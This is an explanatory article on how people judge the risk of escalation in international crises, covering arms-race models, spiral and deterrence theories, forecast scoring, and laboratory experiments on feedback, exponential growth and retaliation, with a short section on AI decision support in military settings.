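# Human judgement of escalation risk in action-reaction cycles and unfamiliar situations

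## What it means to judge the risk of escalation

In international politics, escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a dispute or war. Governments and armed forces that face an armed rival have to estimate whether a step such as sending a warship, returning fire across a border or giving an ally a new weapon will calm the conflict or escalate it. They often have few past cases to learn from. Political scientists, psychologists and forecasters have studied how well people make these judgements. This has become more pressing since armed forces began using artificial intelligence (AI) to help prepare decisions while relying on a person to check the result.

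### Thresholds and cycles

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, gives a widely used definition of escalation: an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. Crossing a threshold could mean using a weapon for the first time or attacking a target that both sides had so far spared. More violence alone does not count as escalation. After Germany introduced gas in the First World War, the Allies used it too, and neither side regarded the reply as much of a further step.

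Suppose two countries claim the same reef. The northern navy sends a patrol boat, the southern navy sends two, and the north replies with a frigate, which southern ships begin to shadow at close range. This is an action-reaction cycle, in which each side's move responds to the other's last move and prompts the next. Whether it is also escalation depends on which moves the two governments regard as crossing a line. A fourth ship at the reef may mean little to either. But suppose the frigate now points its fire-control radar, which guides guns and missiles, at a southern ship. If the northern captain considers this a routine warning and the southern captain considers it the last step before shooting, the conflict has escalated without the northern side knowing it.

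RAND calls this inadvertent escalation, in which a side acts on purpose without realising that the other will see the act as escalatory. Escalation would be deliberate if the northern commander opened fire to force a retreat, and accidental if a crew strayed over a boundary or hit the wrong target. Thresholds can also move during a conflict, and a side can cross one so gradually that nobody notices until later. Escalation can also happen without a cycle. When the 1991 Gulf War was going badly for Iraq, it fired missiles at Israel to improve its position, and Israel stayed out of the war.

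### Three different judgements

A northern admiral who is thinking of sending a second frigate might ask what the southern navy will do next, how likely the standoff is to end in shooting, or how much the second frigate would change that likelihood. People often treat these as the same question, but someone who answers one well may not answer the others well.

Predicting the next move means judging how an opponent will behave. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, argued in *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) that a question such as "What will the enemy do?" carries uncertainty that nobody can remove. Predictions about people lack the accurate models that physical laws provide, and combat data are scarce.

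Estimating the risk of reaching a threshold requires looking further ahead. The admiral may be almost certain that the south will send another ship and still have little idea whether someone will shoot five moves later. One approach is to split the estimate into conditional probabilities, each the chance of one event given that another has already happened. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) does this with a ladder that starts from a clash with twenty-five deaths. The steps above it are a hundred further deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, its use of a nuclear weapon in the region, nuclear use by the United States and a nuclear attack on a US state. If the chance of moving up is 10% at each of the five steps, and no step gets skipped, the chance of reaching the top is one in 100,000. At 1% per step, it is one in ten billion. Two analysts who differ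 modestly about each step can therefore reach very different estimates of the overall risk.

Estimating the effect of one's own move is harder still, because it requires a comparison. If Y₁ is the outcome at the reef when the admiral sends the frigate and Y₀ is the outcome when she keeps it in port, with 1 for shooting and 0 for none, then the effect of sending it is Y₁ − Y₀. If she sends it and a ship opens fire, Y₁ is 1, but the frigate made a difference only if Y₀ would have been 0. She can't observe Y₀, because she can't both send the frigate and keep it in port. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

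Holland described two ways around the problem. A person who flicks a light switch off and on assumes that nothing else in the room has changed, and so uses the earlier observation in place of the missing one. A statistician compares averages over many cases, some with the treatment and some without. Neither works well in a crisis. The southern navy remembers the last frigate, so the second trial is not a repeat of the first, and there are few standoffs to average over. Admirals also send frigates when trouble already looks likely, rather than at random, so standoffs with reinforcements could end in shooting more often even if reinforcements have a calming effect.

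People can make this mistake with forecasts as well as statistics. In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the forecasting company FutureSearch describes asking an AI model for the chance of a billion-dollar disaster caused by AI. The model's estimate was 62% if the United States passed a law pausing the training of advanced AI, and 8% if it did not. Its written explanation was that such a law would pass only after a great shock, which would also make damage likely. The 62% may be a reasonable estimate for the worlds in which the law passes, but a legislator who took it as the effect of voting for the law would be badly misled.

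When the comparison is missing, people tend to supply it from what they already believe. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasting, asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still have existed if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Tetlock (2015) recalled in *Edge Master Class 2015* that conservatives thought it probably would and liberals thought it probably wouldn't. The answers followed ideology so closely that the question could have been used to help measure political views.

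Leaders still act on such comparisons. According to the history cited in the Carnegie Endowment paper, "hawks" in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 favoured whatever seemed most likely to get the Soviet missiles out, while "doves" favoured whatever kept the chance of nuclear war lowest. Both groups were estimating the effects of American moves, but on different outcomes. In early 2025 Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, similarly defended caution about sending long-range weapons to Ukraine by arguing that even a rise from 5 to 15 per cent in the chance of Russian nuclear use would be very serious.

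Advisers sometimes say that an option improves the odds without saying what the odds are, which the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman calls "relative probability". A plan that doubles the chance of success from 5% to 10% will still fail nine times in ten. The CIA's review of Friedman's book *War and Chance* objects that governments rarely reconsider a whole policy. That may be true, but it doesn't change the plan's chance of success.

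### Scoring a forecast

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The officer who drafted the phrase later said he had meant it as a warning that the odds of success were roughly three in ten. President Kennedy came to believe the chiefs had endorsed the plan. Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, uses the episode to argue for probability forecasts, which state the chance of a defined event as a number.

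People who state their judgements as numbers can still disagree widely. When President Obama asked in 2011 how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, the answers ran from 30% to 95%, and he found the discussion more confusing than helpful. Some practitioners reject such estimates altogether. James Mattis, a former US defence secretary, held that nobody can scientifically predict the outcome of a military action. Friedman grants that no known method reliably predicts the outbreak of wars, but replies that anyone who supports a course of action has already judged its chances to be good enough, and that if no option could have better chances than another, there would be nothing to debate. This seems right, though it shows only that people cannot avoid such judgements, not that the judgements are good.

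A sensible starting point is the base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. In *Back to the Brink*, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) counted more than 450 international crises since the end of the First World War, 45% of them without any violence. Someone who knew nothing else about the reef could therefore start with an estimate of about 55% for at least some violence. That estimate depends on which past cases count as comparable. Counting only crises at sea, or only those between neighbours, would probably give a different figure, and each narrowing leaves fewer cases to base the estimate on.

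Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them occur. This is a modest standard, because a forecaster can meet it by repeating the base rate every time, without ever telling a dangerous crisis from a harmless one.

The Brier score also reflects that ability. It is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better.

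| Forecast | What happened | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | The event did not occur | (0.9 − 0)² | 0.81 |
| 90% | The event occurred | (0.9 − 1)² | 0.01 |
| 50% | Either | (0.5 − 0)² or (0.5 − 1)² | 0.25 |

Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, which makes a useful benchmark. Some studies use the scale that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, which runs from 0 to 2. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains that scores for yes-or-no questions are exactly twice as large on that scale, so the benchmark becomes 0.50.

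A score as bad as 0.81 doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because an event with a 90% chance fails to occur one time in ten. A single case can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Judging forecasts in between requires a run of them. If a forecaster gives 90% to ten events and nine occur, her average score is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10, or 0.09. Had she said 100% each time, or 80%, her average would have been 0.10. In general, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she really believes, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds single out as the score's chief merit in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. On ForecastBench, the test of AI forecasting that they describe, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments scored 0.086 and the best AI systems 0.103, after an adjustment for question difficulty.

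The method is less reliable for the rare escalations that matter most. If an event happens once in a thousand cases, a forecaster who always says 0% will average 0.001, which is a nearly perfect score, without ever giving a warning. Tetlock concedes that calibration is very hard to measure for extremely rare events. He proposes at least checking that forecasts are coherent, so that nobody gives a nuclear attack on a particular city a higher chance than a nuclear attack anywhere. The effect of one's own move cannot be scored directly. If the admiral estimates a 20% risk of shooting with the frigate and 10% without it, only the forecast for the option she takes can be checked against what happens.

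### When there is little to compare with

An unfamiliar situation is one for which the judge has few or no comparable past cases with known outcomes. Unfamiliarity is a matter of degree and depends on who is judging. If the ship that the southern navy seizes at the reef has no crew, the admiral can still draw on centuries of naval incidents, but has little evidence about whether the other government regards an empty vessel as property or as territory. The political scientist Paul Musgrave argues in *Counterfactuals and Policy Interventions* that the rarer a case is, the fewer comparisons there are and the weaker the basis for any inference.

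Each of the tools above works less well in unfamiliar situations. The base rate depends on which loose analogy the judge picks, and she has no series of similar past forecasts to show her how well calibrated she is. CSET warns that AI systems are also prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data.

### The machine and the person who checks it

A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends options but leaves the formal decision to a person. According to Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), such systems can describe a situation (for example, by filtering reports), predict developments such as enemy troop movements, and recommend a course of action. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human input once someone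 has switched it on. The distinction can be unclear in practice. The US Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode in which the operator decides to fire and an automatic mode in which the system engages the target by itself.

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that twenty people using the system did targeting work that had taken two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war, and that every US combatant command had licences for it by early 2026. The paper also suggests that such a system could help a senior commander by highlighting an adversary's unusual behaviour, assessing the potential risks and offering ways to mitigate or deter. This is close to the admiral's problem, because assessing those risks means estimating where the behaviour might lead, and suggesting how to deter the adversary requires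 a view of what one's own move would change.

Armed forces respond to worries about this by keeping a human in the loop, who must approve a system's output before it leads to action. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", the US admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026, adding that AI can cut work that took hours or even days to seconds. The human should do more than sign off. A decision-support system does harm only if someone accepts a bad output and acts on it, so Blanchard and Bruun see the safeguard as the user's ability to challenge, correct or disregard what the system presents. Sometimes the user has to catch a plain error, such as the false report about a Chinese ship in 2026. In a crisis, the user also has to supply a judgement of the opponent that the data do not contain.

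Blanchard and Bruun worry that the user may become a passive approver, partly through automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. But even an attentive user can correct a bad estimate of escalation risk only if she has a better one, and officials' own forecasts tend to be overconfident.

### Where evidence can come from

Researchers cannot rerun a crisis or start one to study it, so most of the evidence on these judgements comes indirectly, from theory, laboratory experiments and forecasting studies. Theories of action and reaction predict what rivals would do if they read each other in a certain way, but they do not provide a hit rate. Laboratory experiments deal best with Holland's problem, because experimenters can randomly assign people to different conditions and compare the averages. However, the participants play for small stakes and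 are not responsible for a country. Forecasting studies use real conflicts with known outcomes, but the forecasters watch from outside, and no rival reacts to their predictions.

Expert estimates of nuclear escalation concern the situations that governments fear, but there are almost no outcomes to check them against. In wargames, people play the two sides and respond to each other's moves, which is much closer to a real crisis, although the players know it isn't one. Experiments with AI advice include both the AI and the person who checks it, but usually on a task far narrower than a crisis. Case reports come from real crises, but they rely on memories and whatever files governments release, and each covers only the events that actually happened.

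## What theories of action and reaction say can be predicted

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began describing the causes of war in equations during the First World War. His arms race model, which reached a wider audience in 1960, is still the simplest account of how an action-reaction cycle can build up without either side planning it. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares its role to that of supply and demand curves in economics, which people use to organise their thinking without taking them literally.

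### Richardson's equations

Call the two countries' levels of arms x and y. Richardson wrote their rates of change as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Each country arms faster the more arms its rival has, and k and l measure how strongly the two countries react. Each arms more slowly the more arms it already has, because arms are a burden, measured by a and b. The constants g and h represent grievances, which would make a country arm even against an unarmed rival.

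If ab is greater than kl, the burdens outweigh the reactions and both levels settle at a fixed point. If kl is greater, two countries with grievances go on arming without limit. Two identical countries settle if a is greater than k, each at a level of g/(a − k). Halving the grievance would halve that level, but it wouldn't stop a race in which k is greater than a.

The model is easier to follow in rounds:

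next level = (1 − a) × own level + k × rival's level + g

Suppose a is 0.5 and g is 10 for both countries, and both start with no arms. Their levels are then always equal, so each round multiplies the level by 0.5 + k and adds 10.

| Round | k = 0.40 | k = 0.45 | k = 0.55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 19 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| 3 | 27.1 | 28.5 | 31.5 |
| 10 | 65 | 80 | 126 |
| 20 | 88 | 128 | 331 |
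| In the long run | Settles at 100 | Settles at 200 | Grows without limit |

After three rounds, a pair of countries that will settle at 200 has reached 28.5, and a pair that will never settle has reached 31.5. Someone with perfect figures could already tell them apart, because the increases are shrinking for the first pair (10, 9.5, 9.0) and growing for the second (10, 10.5, 11.0). But intelligence services don't have perfect figures, and a 5% error in a level of about 20 is 1, the whole gap between the pairs after the second round. The early rounds of a cycle are therefore a poor guide to whether it is dangerous, even for an observer who knows that the model is right. People also tend to misread this kind of feedback in laboratory experiments.

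An unstable race can also lead to disarmament. If k is again 0.55 but goodwill replaces the grievance, so that g is −10, the balance point is 200. Two countries that start at 190 will disarm, slowly at first, but if they start at 210 they will race. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, note that in Richardson's work one side's cuts can set off mutual disarmament under some conditions.

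A third country can destabilise a pair that would otherwise be stable. With k at 0.40, any two of three identical countries would settle at 100. If all three react to one another, each round multiplies the level by 0.5 + 0.40 + 0.40, or 1.3, so it grows without limit. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a reaction time to a more elaborate version of the model. Beyond a stability threshold, the rivals either go through recurring cycles of arming, détente and new fear, or end up in what the paper calls a "powder keg".

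### What the equations leave out

Richardson described the equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Each side's reply is always k times whatever the rival has, so the two sides can't strike a bargain, and neither can decide to let a provocation pass. Koh (2016), a dissertation on how states respond to aggression, says that the target can concede, reply in kind or escalate. It treats concession as something a government may choose in order to avoid an unwanted war.

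Richardson's model also doesn't include a decision to use force. Richardson suggested that runaway arming could lead to war, but Smith points out that it could in principle lead to bankruptcy instead. This is a serious gap for the northern admiral at the reef, who needs to know whether anyone will shoot.

The model also has weak empirical support. Richardson fitted it to the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took the exponential growth as support. But spending would also grow exponentially if each country's arms industry pushed it up regardless of the rival, or if both were responding to a third country. Later researchers estimated the equations directly to test whether each side's spending depended on the other's. Smith reports that most surveys of this work find only limited evidence of a stable relationship. India and Pakistan looked like one of the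 better cases from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seemed to break down at about the time both became nuclear powers, so a forecaster could not have relied on it when the stakes rose.

Smith adds that researchers can choose among so many measures, time lags and control variables that they can keep searching until the result confirms what they already believed. This makes an occasional good fit weaker evidence. The best single predictor of a country's arms is usually its own arms in the previous period, which mostly reflects habit.

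### Spirals and deterrence

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two explanations of how wars start. In the spiral model, a state takes a firm step to protect itself, the other side sees a threat and responds in kind, and both become more hostile. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state sees weakness or doubt on the other side and pushes further, so firmness prevents war. According to a teaching handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, both models attribute war to a government adopting a policy that it wrongly believes will make the other side comply, but they differ in what the government misperceives.

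Many spirals arise from the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to make itself safer make its neighbours less safe. If the northern government sends a frigate only to protect its fishermen, the southern government still has to plan for the frigate, because it can't see the motive and the motive could change. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral more broadly, as any conflict that feeds itself, and treats the security dilemma as only one of three sources.

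The admiral's problem is that she has to know which model she is in before she can predict what her own move will do.

| | The south is afraid | The south is testing for weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The north sends a second frigate | The south sends more ships | The south backs off |
| The north holds back | Tension eases | The south takes more |

Watching the south may not help the admiral tell whether its government is frightened or ambitious. If it answers the first frigate with two ships, a believer in the spiral model will say the frigate frightened it, and a believer in the deterrence model will say one frigate was too few. A frightened government and an ambitious one might both have sent those two ships, in which case they are no evidence either way. The admiral would learn more from something the two governments would do differently, such as accepting an offer for both navies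 to leave, though an ambitious government might accept that too and come back later.

Even in hindsight, it isn't always clear whether a conflict was a security dilemma. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Gavin recalls being astonished to realise that Jervis himself had argued that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War, which looks like the obvious example of one. If scholars still disagree about Soviet motives, an officer is unlikely to be sure of a rival's motives in the middle of a standoff.

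*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) analyses how such mistakes might play out over time in a repeated security dilemma where each side sees the other's actions imperfectly. The outcome depends on what each side knows about the other's misperceptions. The two sides eventually cooperate when misperceptions are public, but when they are private, the two can fall into a lasting conflict trap, and if memories are short, conflict comes and goes in cycles. An admiral would have to know what her opponent saw, and what he thinks she saw, to tell which case applied.

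### Risk created on purpose

Leaders can create danger through fear or misjudgement, but Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, argued that they may also create it deliberately. His best-known example is two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other over, because both would die. But one can pressure the other to give in by stepping closer to the edge, onto loose gravel, which makes it more likely that both will fall. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

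Suppose the south values the reef at 5 and would lose 95 in a war. If it stands firm, it either wins the reef or ends up in a war. If p is the chance of war, its expected gain from standing firm is 5(1 − p) − 95p, or 5 − 100p, so standing firm is better than backing down only if p is below 5%. If the north values the reef at 10 and would lose 90 in a war, its limit is 10%. At a 7% risk of war, the south should back down and the north should stand firm.

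The outcome then depends on what the south believes the risk to be. The north gains if it can raise the southern estimate from 4% to 7%, either by bluffing or by making the situation more dangerous. The south has the opposite interest and wants to appear unworried. Schelling made the general point in *The Art of Commitment* that deterrence means influencing the enemy's intentions as well as estimating them. Multiplying escalation probabilities step by step treats the chance at each step as something to find out, but in Schelling's contest both sides are trying to change that chance and have reason to mislead each other about it.

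In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, a roundtable by Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023), Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott object that Schelling's theory removes human choice from the final decision. After an accident or a false warning, a leader still has to decide how to respond, and leaders differ in how well they control fear and anger. The risk therefore depends partly on who is in charge, which makes it harder to estimate from the forces on each side. Joshua Rovner suggests in the same roundtable that brinkmanship threats may do little either to win concessions or to cause escalation.

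The outbreak of war in 1914 is the standard example of leaders losing control of events. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that they did not lose control, and that the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, chose to stop looking for peace and let events take their course. Other historians dispute this. If Trachtenberg is right, the most important question in July 1914 was whether Bethmann Hollweg would keep looking for peace, and a forecaster could not have answered it by studying mobilisation timetables.

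### Do real rivals answer in kind?

Tit-for-tat is a rule for repeated dealings in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which programs played a repeated game where each side gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. But if one player misreads a friendly move as hostile and retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and the two can go on punishing each other for a mistake. In later tournaments with a 1% error rate, a more forgiving version did better. Axelrod and Robert Keohane thought that détente between the United States and the Soviet Union collapsed partly because each side believed the other was exploiting its restraint.

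Governments could follow a rule like this without knowing it, and their next moves would then be fairly easy to predict. To test this, researchers turn news reports into event data, scoring each state's actions towards another from hostile to friendly, and check whether the two states respond to each other. Goldstein and Freeman, in *Three-Way Street*, found reciprocity among the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1948 and 1989. None of the three became more cooperative after hostile treatment. Rajmaira and Ward studied the same three powers but found no short-term reciprocity of the kind Richardson's model implies. Each country's behaviour followed mainly from its own past behaviour, departing from it briefly in crises before returning to normal. Crescenzi and colleagues, who review both studies, call the empirical findings mixed. Joshua Goldstein's later work on the great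 powers found strong inertia and weak responses, short of full tit for tat.

This suggests that k in Richardson's equations, the strength of a state's reaction to its rival, is often small compared with the effect of habit. A prediction that a rival will keep acting roughly as it has may be right most of the time, but it will fail when a crisis begins, which is when the admiral needs it.

Records of crises show more reciprocity than records of ordinary relations. In *Reciprocating Influence Strategies*, Leng (1993) found that states in militarised crises tended to answer both threats and concessions in kind, and Crescenzi and colleagues report that his results were stronger for threats. States that followed a reciprocating strategy were also the most successful at reaching a peaceful outcome on good terms. *Reciprocating Influence Strategies in Interstate Crisis Bargaining* (1993), also by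 Leng, links success to showing resolve before offering cooperation, offering rewards as well as threatening punishment, and stating intentions openly. Neither of Jervis's models fits these findings exactly, because firmness helped only when combined with flexibility. However, governments didn't choose these strategies at random, and they may have reciprocated when the other side already looked willing to settle.

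*Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* (Frank, Obradovich and colleagues, 2018), the broadest search for reciprocity, used news events from 1995 to 2015 to look for pairs of countries in which each detectably influenced the other's behaviour. It found 47. These pairs were more likely than others to answer conflict with conflict, but also more likely to return to cooperation within days. The researchers regard 47 as a minimum, because their method can miss countries that interact only occasionally. Russia and Ukraine are one of the pairs they identified. The tendency to return to cooperation is an average over many pairs and many small disputes, and it evidently did not prevent the invasion of 2022.

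In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) compared the spiral and deterrence models using written summaries of 475 crises from the past century. Expert coders and a language model listed the actions in each sentence, and a statistical model was trained to predict how many more sentences describing events would follow. An action counted as escalatory if more of the crisis tended to follow it. Mobilisations, weapons tests and ultimatums usually came with a longer crisis still ahead, which fits poorly with the deterrence model, while intense fighting usually came near the end, which fits poorly with the spiral model. The researchers conclude that neither model has much predictive value, and that states more often mirror each other, escalating or easing off when the other side does.

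This is the largest body of evidence on the question, but its measure is odd for anyone worried about war, because it counts it as de-escalation when a crisis ends quickly because one army crushes the other. The researchers also stress that their findings are correlations. For example, mediation tends to come shortly before the end of a crisis, perhaps because governments accept it once they are ready to stop. The admiral therefore can't conclude that a mediator, let alone an attack, would end the standoff.

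### Why so many disputes stop

In the count by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, 45% of crises passed without any violence, whereas most serious quarrels would keep going if states mirrored each other perfectly. One reason is that governments often don't reply. Paul Hensel and Paul Diehl found that the target of a military threat was less likely to answer with one of its own when little was at stake, when the threat involved no actual force, or when the target was much weaker. A history of conflict between the two states made a military reply more likely. Lebovic (2003), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, estimated how much hostility the superpowers would tolerate before they were likely to retaliate. According to Crescenzi and colleagues, he found that the United States tolerated more than the Soviet Union, and that both tolerated more after a period of cooperation.

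In Richardson's model, a small provocation gets a small reply, so the reply to a patrol boat would help to predict the reply to a frigate. With a threshold of this kind, the south may ignore three patrol boats and then react sharply to the fourth, so its earlier calm, though real, would be a bad guide to its later reaction.

Governments also see many of the same dangers that theorists do, and respond to them. *Tipping Points* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes crises hard to predict even in principle. A government that knows its rival is determined will ask for less, so the rival's determination affects the terms of the deal more than the chance of a fight. Outside mediators step in where trouble looks likely and prevent some of the escalation a forecaster would have predicted. Because surprise is valuable in a conflict, each side also has a reason to avoid the move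 everyone expects.

The forecasting record they review fits this argument. In one model of disputes between states, 125 cases had a high predicted risk, and only 44 of them led to a dispute. A civil-war model did better at ruling out war. Of 134 cases it rated as low risk, 132 stayed free of war, while 13 of the 30 with elevated risk had a civil war. The model's warnings were useful because the rate of war was about 1.5% in the low-risk cases and 43% in the elevated-risk ones, but most of the warnings were still false alarms.

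Chen and colleagues explain the pattern by separating the conditions that make a crisis possible from the events that set it off. Power balances, alliances and old rivalries help identify the dangerous pairs of countries, but they change too slowly to explain why a crisis breaks out in a particular month. By 1995, China's growing strength and American ties with Taiwan had made a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait possible for some time. Chen and colleagues explain its July timing by politics inside the Chinese Communist Party, which earlier that year had given President Jiang Zemin reasons to take a hard line.

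## Laboratory experiments on feedback and retaliation

Records of real disputes show what governments did, but rarely how well they understood the action-reaction cycle they were in. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher sets the rules and can compare what people do with what would have worked best. Some experiments test how people manage a system that responds to their actions after a delay. Others test how people retaliate when harmed, or react to the threat of harm.

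### Orders already placed

At the reef, weeks may pass between the order to send a ship and its arrival. John Sterman, of MIT's business school, studied delays of this kind with a board game in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987, published in a journal in 1989). Four players run a beer supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and decide how much to order from the next player up the chain, and the beer arrives some weeks later. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case owed but not delivered costs a dollar. Players may not talk to one another. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from then on.

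Sterman had records from 192 players and analysed the 44 whose games were free of serious bookkeeping errors. The players were MIT students and business executives. On average, a team's costs were ten times what it could have achieved by following a simple ordering rule with the same limited information. Weekly customer orders rose by only four cases, but weekly factory orders rose by 28, from 4 to an average peak of 32. Players first ran out of beer and some weeks later had far too much.

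Sterman's explanation is that players lose track of what they have already ordered. He compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes, and stops only when the first plate arrives. To measure the effect, he fitted a rule to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on the way)

Here α is how quickly the player tries to close a gap, and β is the share, from 0 to 1, of the beer on the way that the player takes into account. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players were above two-thirds. The players had the information they needed to account for this beer, because each kept a written record of their orders.

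Most players blamed outside events for the swings, although customer demand had changed only once. Sterman suggests that this belief kept them from learning, because it gave them no reason to examine their own orders. A northern admiral at the reef would make the same mistake if she attributed every southern ship to southern ambition and never considered that some were sent in response to her own.

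Uncertainty about customer demand does not seem to cause the swings in orders. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed the usual business reasons for such swings and told every player how demand was distributed, but the swings persisted.

The psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied delay with simulated forest fires, in which a participant acts as fire chief and sends out units. An order may take time to reach a unit, the unit may take time to get the fire under control, or the report may come in late. In each case the fire chief sees no result for a while, and can't tell which delay is the cause without more information. The admiral has the same difficulty if she sees no reaction from the south to her frigate, because the southern government may have decided to let the matter pass, or its ships may already be on the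 way.

Most studies of tasks like these have found that people do worse than simple rules would, especially when their decisions have delayed and indirect effects. Brief training on common errors improved people's scores in two computer simulations, one about fires. Even veteran firefighters have made poor choices in simulated emergencies.

### Growth that looks like a straight line

If each reply in a cycle is larger than the last by the same proportion, the replies grow exponentially. People tend to underestimate this kind of growth. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that in Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria's classic 1975 experiment, 90% of participants estimated less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth of it.

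Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarised the earlier results with a formula in which people continue a series as if its exponent were less than a fifth of the true one. If something doubled every round, people would expect it to grow by about 15% a round. After ten rounds, they would expect it to reach four times its starting level, when it would actually reach 1,024 times. However, Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, describes the 1975 experiment as flawed research that became famous during the COVID-19 pandemic, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact size of the error.

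In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans online to guess the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). On average, participants underestimated the growth by 46%. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they misjudged how fast cases were growing rather than consistently underestimating the number of cases.

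Two corrections reduced the bias and increased support for social distancing. The first, a three-sentence warning that cases were doubling every three days, made people's guesses less flat but didn't remove the error. In a further study, everyone learned the doubling time and then estimated the number of cases after fifteen days, which is five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. People who worked this out in five three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than people who jumped straight to the answer. Lammers and colleagues note that earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed, and they suggest that people were more receptive this time because the threat was personal and constantly in the news. An international crisis would probably share both features.

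Clearer displays can help as well. On a logarithmic scale, each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. The 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* came close to the right answer with such a scale and fell well short with an ordinary one. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and also found smaller errors with a logarithmic scale. Errors were also smaller with cleaner data and among people who knew more mathematics. Another method is to show a quantity that shrinks, such as the number of days between incidents instead of the number of incidents a week. This considerably reduced the error in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, although only about a quarter of the people who saw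 numbers gave answers that met the statistical standard. Adding more data points did not help Wagenaar and Timmers' participants. Paying people for correct answers doesn't seem to remove the bias either, according to earlier work cited by Lammers and colleagues.

People also underestimate what slowing the growth would achieve, a judgement closer to the admiral's question about the effect of her own move. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants estimated how many cases there would be with fast growth, how many with slow growth, and how many slowing the growth would prevent. The third answer should equal the difference between their other two answers. Depending on the wording, 66% or 76% of the people in the comparison gave a smaller number.

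### Matching a push, repaying a loss

*Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) tested whether two people in a fight could both be sincere when each insists that the other hit harder. Six pairs of adults took turns pressing on each other's finger through a device that measured the force. The researchers told each person to press exactly as hard as the other had just pressed, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose by an average of 38% per turn, a rate that would multiply it by about thirteen over eight turns.

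In a follow-up experiment with twelve other people, a motor pressed on each person's finger, and the person then tried to reproduce the force. People used too much force when they pressed with their own finger, but were much more accurate when they controlled the motor with a joystick. The researchers proposed that the brain predicts what a movement will feel like and subtracts part of the prediction, so a force that people produce themselves feels about half as strong as the same force from outside.

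An admiral who orders out a frigate is in much the same position as the person with the joystick, because governments don't physically feel their own naval deployments. The sensory mechanism therefore gives no reason to expect escalation between states. But the same arithmetic applies to them. If both sides, for any reason, underestimate their own moves relative to the other side's, their moves will grow steadily even when both honestly try to reply in kind.

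One such reason may be that people judge what they lose differently from what they receive. In *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take*, Keysar and colleagues (2008) ran five experiments with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has no say. According to Scientific American, some dictators started with $100 and gave part of it away, while others started with nothing and took part of the other player's $100. People repaid giving in similar measure, but they repaid taking more selfishly, even when both left them with the same amount. Boaz Keysar said that someone who gives you $50 seems more generous than someone who takes $30 from you, although the second person leaves you with $70.

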